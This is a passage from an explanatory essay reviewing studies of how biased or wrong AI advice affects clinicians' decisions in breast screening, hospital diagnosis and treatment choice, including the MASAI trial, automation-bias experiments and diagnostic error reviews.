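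On the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, however, the readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21%. Bernstein and colleagues saw the reverse. The way the advice was presented may explain the difference. In the chest X-ray study, an experimenter read the word "abnormal" aloud. Taib's readers saw an outline with a suspicion score, and a low score could be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, shows a healthy woman whose marks scored only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm about her on their own, and only two did so with the AI. Another possible explanation is that the readers recalled fewer women the second time, which would have produced both changes.

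*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar shift among radiologists reading exams from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The AI software flagged scores of 40 and above, a threshold chosen for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With its advice, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while their specificity, the share of healthy women they cleared, rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers they had found without the software and found 16 additional ones.

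The details are consistent with a subtle bias. The two readers changed from flagging to clearing 168 times and from clearing to flagging only six times, and 57 of the 168 women they newly cleared had cancer. They changed their minds more often over faint signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than over distinct ones, such as specks of calcium. Two radiologists read every image and discussed the doubtful ones, but all of them had seen the same AI score, so the second reader was not an independent check on it.

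A second reader can still be useful. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed the marks of a first reader, sometimes an AI and sometimes a colleague. They recovered 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%) and corrected 49% of the false alarms. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from the AI as an equally wrong one from a colleague, though mostly when it was a false alarm.

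Experience may protect radiologists better against false alarms than against false all-clears. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, false alarms from an AI reduced the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 19 in 30. But Taib's readers, who were also experienced, overlooked the cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

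None of these studies reliably shows how often radiologists in a working clinic would follow wrong advice. The advice was wrong far more often than it would be from a saleable product, and no patient's health depended on the answer. Radiologists in a clinic might be misled more often, because an advisor that is rarely wrong gives them little chance to learn to distrust it, or less often, because the researchers deliberately picked difficult images. The studies do support a narrower claim, that radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have caught when an AI wrongly implies that an image is normal.

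### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested an advisor in ordinary practice, with results that look far more encouraging. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first looking without them.

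| | AI support | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it met that aim. Gommers and colleagues found that the interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the apparent 12% reduction could be chance. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase.

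That gain is a little hard to interpret because two large groups formed at random should contain roughly equal numbers of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance is unlikely to explain all 65 extra cancers. The AI presumably led to earlier diagnosis of some cancers, whose counterparts in the comparison group will turn up at the next mammogram. Others might never have caused harm, but detecting them still raises the measured sensitivity. Reassuringly, each group had three of the lowest-grade ductal cancers in situ, although the AI group had more in situ cancers overall (68, compared with 45). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that none of the trial's reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

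MASAI is consistent with the studies of wrong advice, because it measured the net effect of an advisor that was usually right. Each woman's images were read either with AI or without it, so the 76 extra cancers could mean that the AI helped radiologists find 76 and caused them to miss none, or that it helped them find 120 and caused them to miss 44. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could separate gains from losses only because their radiologists read every image twice.

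The radiologists also often overruled the AI. They were told to recall every woman in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Under this system, two sceptical radiologists read each scan the AI flags, while only one reads a low-scoring scan, after seeing a score that suggests cancer is unlikely.

### A biased advisor in the same seat

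That difference in attention was deliberate. Lång and colleagues write that they designed the procedure to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist who knows that an image is low-risk should raise fewer false alarms, and one who knows that it is high-risk should look harder. This makes sense when the scores are sound. In their analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 images that scored 10, but in only six of the 30,464 that scored 7 or lower, so expecting nothing in the low-scoring images was almost always correct.

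Suppose the advisor gives a 7 to a kind of tumour that deserves a 10. Only one radiologist then reads the image, without the marks that would have pointed to the tumour, and sees a score that in the past has meant cancer in about one case in 5,000. This one wrong score raises e, a and u in the formula for harm, because the advice is wrong, the radiologist is more likely to accept it and the next check is gone.

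The reader studies allow a rough estimate of the combined effect of losing the second reader and misdirecting the first. Taib's readers missed 29% of these cancers without AI and 61% when the AI had left the cancers unmarked. If a second reader catches 38% of what the first misses, as in Sossavi's study, two radiologists without AI would miss about 18 of 100 such tumours (29 × 0.62), while one radiologist with a falsely reassuring AI would miss 61. The numbers come from different sets of unusually hard images, so the true gap could be much smaller, but the two effects clearly compound each other.

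Directing attention is also how an advisor helps. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade magazine, describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI support looked at lesions for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, while their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. They were at least as accurate as without AI. They shifted their attention from the rest of the breast to the places the AI pointed to, which helps as long as those are the right places.

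MASAI could not have ruled out a modest bias of this kind. If the advisor had caused ten more interval cancers, the AI group would have had 92 instead of 82, still one fewer than the comparison group, and screening with AI support would still have found more cancers with less work. One result looks like what a small bias would produce. Screening with AI support found more of most kinds of tumour but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more often found between screening rounds. The difference is well within the range of chance. Hernström and colleagues mention a smaller Spanish study with the same pattern, but also a retrospective study that did not support the idea that the AI scores lobular cancers too low. The trial did not record ethnicity, so we can't tell from it whether the system worked less well for any ethnic group.

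Better evidence may come from two analyses that Lång described in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The team is checking which interval cancers were visible on the earlier images, and is running the same AI on the comparison group's mammograms. The second analysis could identify cancers that two radiologists found without AI but that the AI would have scored low.

A sound advisor can also become biased after its trial ends. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past cases from Britain's NHS, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. When the researchers then ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without affecting patients' care, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset its threshold. In *Mammogram Interpretation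 and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that experienced radiologists used to a good system may overlook a change after a software update to the AI or the X-ray machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly re-test its system on a separate set of local cases.

### A score that measured the wrong thing

Screening can also be done without images. The American risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 was used to select patients for a closer look. It used health care costs as a proxy for illness and tended to pass over Black patients.

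According to Sánchez, the audit covered 49,618 primary care patients, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. The product belonged to a class of tools that health systems apply to about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. Nobody has shown that every tool in that class has the same flaw.

A simple headcount would have missed the bias. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected for extra help, so the score might have seemed to favour them. Obermeyer's team found the bias by comparing how ill Black and white patients were at the same score. This required a measure of illness separate from cost, as well as health records for the people who were not selected. Many screening programmes have no such records for the people they clear.

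Sánchez stresses that the 46.5% share under a corrected score comes from a simulation, not from a correction in practice. At that share, 288 of every 1,000 places would have gone to different people. Better training on the same target would not have helped, because the score already predicted costs accurately. The doctors who received its list could not see who was missing from it.

A later case shows that a deployed risk score can also be plainly inaccurate without anyone noticing. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez describes a 2021 test on 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, which tells them little about the overall error rate. The model was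 inaccurate rather than subtly biased, and its patients had nurses and doctors around them who could spot sepsis without an alert. A small bias in a programme that sends people home could therefore go unnoticed for longer.

### What extra referrals do to other patients

The formula for harm counts only people who receive wrong advice. An advisor biased toward flagging can also hurt people it never assessed, because they need the same scanners and specialists as the people it flags.

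The best evidence comes from NHS-Galleri, a trial of a blood test rather than an AI. The test checks blood for DNA from many kinds of cancer at once, and the trial included 142,942 people without symptoms (*Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*, The ASCO Post). Eight of England's 21 cancer regions took part. Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) compared them with the other 13 in *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial*. They measured how many patients waited more than 28 days for an answer, using almost 1.9 million referrals for suspected cancers of the head and neck, lung, and upper digestive tract.

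In the first six months of the trial, the share of referred patients who were delayed rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the participating regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3% elsewhere. After adjustment, taking part was associated with an increase of 3.4 percentage points. The increase was 4.8 points in the next six months and was no longer statistically significant after that. Referrals also rose at first, by about 24 per 100,000 people.

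Ranji, a physician who directs a centre for diagnostic research, argues in *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis* that scanners, specialists and biopsy appointments are limited, so more referrals mean a longer queue for everyone. More than 90% of people referred for suspected cancer in the UK turn out not to have it. Ranji fears that AI will have the same effect on the queue. The explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because the regions were not assigned at random and were recovering from the pandemic at different speeds. Mann and colleagues call the increase modest, and they did not measure whether the delays harmed anyone.

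A well-calibrated advisor need not overload the next stage. In MASAI, the advisor led to only 83 more recalls among 53,000 women, and 76 of those women had cancer. The number of extra referrals depends on where the threshold is set and how often radiologists overrule the advice.

False alarms complicate the most natural remedy for missed tumours, which is to lower the threshold for marking an image. AuntMinnie quotes Taib's team as advising developers to concentrate on reducing false all-clears, since radiologists can dismiss false alarms. A lower threshold would do that, and the woman with the score of 38 would get a second look. But each extra mark takes time to dismiss. Taib's readers needed a median of 34 seconds for images with four or more marks, and 25 seconds for images with none. Any woman whose false alarm they failed to dismiss would join the queue for diagnosis, ahead of someone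 who had found a lump.

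## What happens when the advice is biased at diagnosis?

A woman recalled after screening gets new images and sees a doctor, so there is much more evidence for checking a biased advisor at diagnosis than at screening. But a diagnosis also settles more than a screening score does. It determines the treatment, and it ends the search for other explanations, because doctors who believe they know what is wrong stop ordering tests to find out. Doctors also copy the diagnosis into referral letters and discharge summaries, where colleagues tend to read it as a fact about the patient rather than someone's judgment.

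*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who came to a Swiss hospital with a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and gave antibiotics. They also thought there might be a blood clot in the lungs, and when the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they suspected the clot was the cause. The real cause was necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin, and the patient needed emergency surgery the next morning. No AI had advised the doctors, who fitted each new sign to a diagnosis they already had in mind.

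### A deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a subtly misaligned advisor, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs had suddenly stopped supplying enough oxygen. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, lab results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each of three diseases was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

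Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of those six, the predictions came from a systematically biased model. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* gives the example of a model that leaned toward heart failure when the patient was overweight. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation, which was an X-ray highlighting the areas that had most influenced the model.

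| What the clinicians saw | Correct judgments | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, and even that could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news site for hospital doctors, that the team had made the explanations obviously wrong. They highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the patient's condition, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. For the overweight patients, the explanation highlighted body fat. Perhaps some clinicians found that reasonable, since obesity raises the risk of heart failure.

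Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have. Such a diagnosis can lead directly to treatment. But clinicians judged each disease separately, so one who wrongly diagnosed heart failure could still have correctly diagnosed the same patient's pneumonia. Some of these patients would have received the right drug plus an unnecessary one.

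Half of the AI-assisted cases in the experiment were biased, far more than a hospital would see from a subtly biased product. Suppose the bias affected one case in 20 and the effects in the table carried over unchanged. Clinicians would then be 2.2 points more accurate on average with the AI than without it (0.95 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 11.3). Overall accuracy would fall only if the bias affected more than about a fifth of all cases. Below that level, it would improve even though overweight patients got worse diagnoses.

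The experiment was a web survey in which each case ended with the clinician's judgment. It shows how far biased advice can shift a diagnosis, but clinicians could not order another test or see how the patient responded to treatment.

### Wrong advice from language models

Jabbour's model gave predictions, but a language model can also argue for its answer in fluent prose. Several trials have tested what doctors do when a language model's answer is wrong.

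*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

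Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. This 14-point gap is an average over all six cases, but the advice had planted errors in only three. If those errors did no damage in the other three cases, accuracy in the affected cases was about 29 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, so the gap in the affected cases may have been around 40 points among those who did.

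The comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of correct advice, not the harm of biased advice. The 20 hours of training clearly didn't solve the problem, but the trial can't show whether the training was useless, since everyone took it and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Novices may gain little even from good advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so a supervisor could not have identified the errors by asking how sure they were.

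*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers the most encouraging evidence that experience protects against biased advice. In the study, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with the help of an AI that was wrong in about a fifth of the cases. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when its answer came with a fluent explanation. Medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more. A separate group of 623 laypeople had the easier task of distinguishing melanoma from a harmless mole. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only its prediction and by 21.1 points if a language model explained it.

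In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use its explanation to form an opinion in the first place. That makes sense, but another possibility is that the physicians had few correct answers for bad advice to spoil. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, because the task was hard and they had to type in the name of the disease themselves. Jabbour's clinicians started at 73% and lost a good deal of accuracy.

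The physicians' resistance also depended on when they saw the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia (DBMI), reports that physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, and that this effect was particularly strong when a language model explained the suggestion.

Specialists in other fields are also susceptible to wrong advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Clinicians who had finished their training used the suggestions differently from those who hadn't.

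### What makes a wrong diagnosis convincing

A subtly biased advisor would rarely recommend something absurd, so it matters how doctors respond to wrong advice that looks credible. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied one such case, wrong answers with citations, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

In one study, researchers built a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to sources. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered on their own, then saw the assistant's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

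In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the assistant had a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where none of the sources seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, and a physician who was already half persuaded may have read the sources generously. Still, the difference is very large, and it is especially worrying when the bias is subtle, because the literature usually offers some support for each of two defensible options. An advisor that leans toward another scan in six months rather than a biopsy now could cite a real guideline every time.

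In the example of 10,000 people, a bias at diagnosis led to 3.4 fewer good outcomes after a second opinion had caught 60% of the errors. If doctors adopt wrong advice as often as Chanda's physicians did overall, the loss drops to 1.2. It is 2.2 if a citation always seems to support the advice and 0.3 if none does. The same bias could thus do about eight times as much harm when citations seem to support it as when they don't. Even 2.2 may be too low for a busy clinic, since every physician in the study had to commit to an answer before seeing the assistant's.

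The format of the advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, which included mistakes. When GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis, 25–31% of the radiologists' answers matched it if it came with little or no explanation, and 30% if it came with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, 63–80% of the answers matched the top one.

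That is surprising, because doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. A list of five may look as if someone has already considered the alternatives. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and the radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes without it.

Spitzer and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations than Jabbour's team. Their radiologists were most accurate when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, scoring 12.2 points higher than when they worked alone. Part of that gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only an answer. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

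### How diagnoses go wrong without AI

A biased advisor would add its errors to the ones doctors already make. Marx and colleagues reviewed the records of patients admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022, stopping once they had found at least 50 with a diagnostic error. Of the 347 patients reviewed, 52 (15%) had a total of 61 errors. The errors harmed 43 patients, five severely and most moderately, for example through a longer stay or an invasive procedure.

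In 40 of the 52 patients (76.9%), doctors failed to consider the right diagnosis or considered it late. In 31, they failed to order a necessary test or ordered it late, and in 26, they gave too much weight to a competing diagnosis. These categories overlap heavily, and each error had almost seven contributing factors on average.

If the usual problem is that nobody thought of the right disease, an advisor could help a lot by naming it. But an advisor that systematically leaves a disease off its list would do harm that is hard to see, because every suggestion on the list might be reasonable. The doctor would have to think of the missing disease unaided, which doctors in the Swiss hospitals had failed to do.

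Diagnostic errors are also hard to recognise afterwards. The two reviewers were experienced internists who had the complete record, including what happened later, yet they independently agreed on an error in only 18 patients. Most of the others were classified as errors only after discussion with senior colleagues. An auditor looking for a small bias in an advisor's diagnoses has a harder task.

Legal records give a different picture of where diagnosis goes wrong. Krevat, Samuel and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings*, reviewed 122 American malpractice claims in which an electronic record may have contributed to a diagnostic error. The diagnosis was missed or delayed in 87 of the claims and wrong in 33. Testing was involved in 112 (91.8%) and the doctor's assessment in only 26 (21.3%). The way the researchers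 chose the claims probably explains much of this difference. Doctors order tests and read results through the electronic record, so problems with the record will mostly show up in testing.

### The most frequent errors and the most harmful ones

The number of errors at each stage can be a misleading guide to which stage is most dangerous. In *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory*, van Moll, Egberts and colleagues (2023) classified 327 incident reports about laboratory tests at a large hospital in Utrecht by whether the error occurred before the analysis (ordering the test, drawing the blood, getting it to the machine), during it, or after it (reporting and interpreting the result).

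| When the error happened | Reports | With major or disastrous harm | Share of that phase's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before analysis | 252 (77.1%) | 10 | 4.0% |
| During analysis | 44 (13.5%) | 8 | 18.2% |
| After analysis | 26 (8.0%) | 7 | 26.9% |

(The remaining five reports could not be classified. The paper's abstract links severe harm to 40%, 32% and 28% for the three phases, which are shares of the 25 severe cases and not the risk per error.)

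An error after the analysis was nearly seven times as likely to do serious harm as one before it. This is because when a tube of blood goes missing, there is no result, so a nurse draws more and the patient loses some time. But a wrong number looks like any other result, so doctors act on it.

A baby's blood test showed a lipase level of 858, up from 51 the day before. Lipase is an enzyme that rises when the pancreas is inflamed, so doctors suspected pancreatitis and started giving the baby extra fluids. The next day an ultrasound showed nothing wrong and a new test gave 41. The laboratory then reanalysed the sample that had given 858 and got 28.

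Errors before analysis were individually the mildest, but they were so frequent that they caused more of the severe cases than errors in either of the other phases. The counts are small, though, and come from voluntary reports. The harm was unknown for 19% of the errors after analysis, compared with 8% of those before it.

An advisor's biased diagnosis is more like the false lipase result than the lost tube. Nothing is missing, so nobody has an obvious reason to repeat the work.

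### Thirty models and one cancer

How someone can check for an error also depends on whether it leaves a gap or a wrong answer. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 language models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. They divided care into six phases and listed the requirements for each patient at each phase. An AI judge then marked whether the model met each requirement, left it out or got it wrong.

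| Phase | Decisions omitted | Decisions wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work-up (choosing the tests) | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis (naming the disease) | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging (how far it has spread) | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Managing side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Diagnosis, in the broad sense of deciding what is wrong, includes work-up, diagnosis and staging, but these stages need different checks. During work-up, a reviewer who checks whether each recommended test is appropriate will find almost no problems, because nearly all of them are. The models instead left out tests the patient needed, such as screening for hepatitis B or a hearing test before treatment. To find these omissions, the reviewer needs a separate list of what the patient should have, preferably written before looking at the advice.

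A completeness check would be nearly useless in staging, because the models almost always gave a stage. Their errors were in misjudging which tissues the tumour had invaded, counting harmless lymph nodes as cancerous, or misapplying the rules for combining the findings. To catch these errors, the reviewer has to work out the stage again from the scans. This takes longer, but a wrong stage can lead to treatment that is too harsh or too weak.

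The table pools all 30 models, some small and weak. GPT-5.1, the best overall, omitted only 1.9% of the work-up decisions but got 29.4% of its staging decisions wrong. With a strong model, reviewers should therefore spend less time looking for gaps and more time redoing the staging. Zhang and colleagues also found that a vaguely worded request lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models. A detailed, checklist-like request improved quality in 28 models, but it also led 28 models to make more claims that the patient's record didn't support.

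Nobody had biased these models on purpose, but their ordinary mistakes could hide a bias. During work-up, a tendency to leave out one expensive scan would be hard to notice if the advisor left out many other things as well. A tendency to understage tumours would be easier to detect if somebody independently staged a sample of the same patients.

The study covers a single cancer, and its AI judge agreed with human experts on 80% of items, while the experts agreed with each other on 84%. It also gave each model the patient's real record at every phase, so a model that got the cancer's stage wrong did not have to base its treatment plan on that mistake. The high error rate in staging therefore doesn't show how much the errors would have harmed patients.

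### Is diagnosis the worst place for a bias?

The argument for this starts with the fact that everyone who treats the patient afterwards works from the diagnosis, and many later checks depend on it being correct. A pharmacist who compares a prescription for heart failure with a record that lists heart failure will find that they match. If the patient really has pneumonia, the pharmacist will miss the error, however careful the check.

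A wrong diagnosis can also harm a patient in two ways, because she gets a treatment she doesn't need while her real disease goes untreated. A poor choice of drug for the right disease usually does only part of that harm. In the example of 10,000 people, bias led to 3.4 fewer good outcomes at diagnosis and 5.1 fewer at treatment, but every lost outcome counted the same. If a wrong diagnosis did 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong treatment, which doesn't seem far-fetched, bias would be equally harmful at both stages.

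A sick patient in a hospital, by contrast, keeps producing evidence. The baby's mistaken diagnosis of pancreatitis lasted about a day. Marx and colleagues describe a patient whose mind had deteriorated over two weeks and whose earlier brain scan had suggested possible vascular dementia. Another scan and a lumbar puncture did not explain the decline. Then a recording of the brain's electrical activity pointed to epilepsy instead, and the patient's rapid improvement on an epilepsy drug supported that diagnosis.

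Cases like these probably make correction look more common than it is. Reviewers recognise a diagnostic error mostly because something later in the record contradicts the diagnosis. If nothing does, perhaps because the patient recovered anyway, the error looks like a correct diagnosis. Correction also often comes too late, as the 43 harmed patients in the Swiss study suggest.

How soon evidence contradicts the advice depends on the direction of the advisor's bias. If the advisor tends to recommend waiting, the woman with the lump has another scan in six months, which can reveal the mistake. If it tends to read biopsy samples as harmless, she is in much the same position as the woman with the score of 38, except that she also has the reassurance of a biopsy.

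## What happens when the advice is biased at treatment?

Most people have left the pipeline before treatment. In the 10,000-person example, the screening advisor assesses everyone, the diagnostic advisor assesses the 1,080 people whom screening flags, and the treatment advisor assesses only about 135. A biased treatment advisor can therefore harm fewer people, but its advice comes just before the action, which is sometimes permanent.

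Of those 135 patients, 49 or 50 are healthy people with a false diagnosis. The earlier comparison of the three stages counted only ill patients, so it left out part of the harm from a bias toward harsher treatment. If the advisor moves one patient in ten from a drug to an operation, surgeons perform 13 or 14 extra operations, about five of them on people who never had the disease.

The bias is also harder to detect because few patients reach treatment. Detecting a shift as large as the one in the drug-advertising experiment takes about 480 cases. A programme that treats 135 of every 10,000 people it screens would have to screen about 36,000 people to reach that number. To detect the two-point shift, it would have to screen 1.3 million.

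A wrong treatment does more harm when it can't be undone. If a blood pressure drug makes a patient dizzy, the doctor can stop it and the patient has lost a few weeks, but an operation is permanent. For many early breast cancers, removing the lump and giving radiotherapy leads to about the same survival as removing the whole breast. If an advisor is biased toward the larger operation, a patient may lose a breast she could have kept. As long as the cancer stays away, every follow-up visit will look like a success, and no later test will show that she didn't need the larger operation.

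### Two decisions about the same case

Most experiments with wrong advice measure a single decision, but Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) measured two in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case described the images in words and included an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Each case also had a second version with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

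The residents first assigned the case a BI-RADS category. They then chose between a biopsy, more images, an early follow-up scan and routine yearly screening. This second step is still part of diagnosis, since nobody is treating a cancer yet, but it is a choice of action, whereas the category is a judgment about what the images show. Few experiments compare the two.

| Residents | Decision | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
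| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 | Category | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| All 20 | Next step | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Junior (years 1–3) | Category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Junior (years 1–3) | Next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Senior (years 4–5) | Category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Senior (years 4–5) | Next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Across all residents, the drop of 16.7 points for the next step (95% confidence interval 7 to 27) was statistically significant, and the drop of 10.7 points for the category (0 to 22) was not. The two intervals overlap for most of their length, so the difference between the drops could easily be chance and is weak evidence that wrong advice distorts actions more than judgments.

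As a second argument, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that when residents had the category right, 19.4% of them still followed the wrong estimate in choosing the next step. A wrong category with the right next step occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. They conclude that trainees classify lesions independently but defer to the estimate when deciding what to do. However, these percentages don't fit the paper's totals. With wrong estimates, the residents chose the right next step 101 times out of 150 and the right category only 93 times. Answers with the right step and the wrong category must therefore outnumber those with the right category and the wrong step by eight.

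The effect on junior residents is much clearer. They chose the right next step for 23 of 25 cancers when the AI's estimate was right and for 12 of 25 when it was wrong. Some of that gap reflects help from the correct estimates, but how much is unknown because no resident judged a case without AI.

The seniors hardly changed, perhaps because the errors were so crude. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the seniors' median confidence in them was 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3 for the juniors. The seniors also had no images to search, since the text described what was there. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, who read real mammograms, did much worse when the advice was wrong. The seniors might not have noticed an estimate just 10 points too low, though it would also have had less effect on what they did.

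### Information and recommendations

Outside medicine, researchers have asked whether it matters which part of a job a machine takes over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. It divides work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a hospital, for example, one machine might sound an alarm about abnormal symptoms, another suggest a diagnosis, a third recommend a treatment and a fourth run an infusion pump.

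Researchers later pooled 18 experiments, most of them with students doing simulated tasks, to see how the degree of automation affects performance. People performed better with more automation as long as it worked. When it broke down and they had to take over, those who had relied on more automation tended to do worse. This loss in performance seemed to grow steeply once the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. A likely reason is that people lose track of the situation when they merely approve a choice instead of making it themselves.

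If this carried over to medicine, biased treatment advice would be more dangerous than biased diagnostic advice. But the evidence for the steep rise is limited. Only six of the 18 experiments compared analysing with choosing, and only two of those six measured how people performed the main task after a breakdown. Operators also know when a machine has broken down, whereas a biased advisor keeps working and nobody knows they need to take over. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt more generally that models built on constrained, artificial tasks describe what operators do in complex systems.

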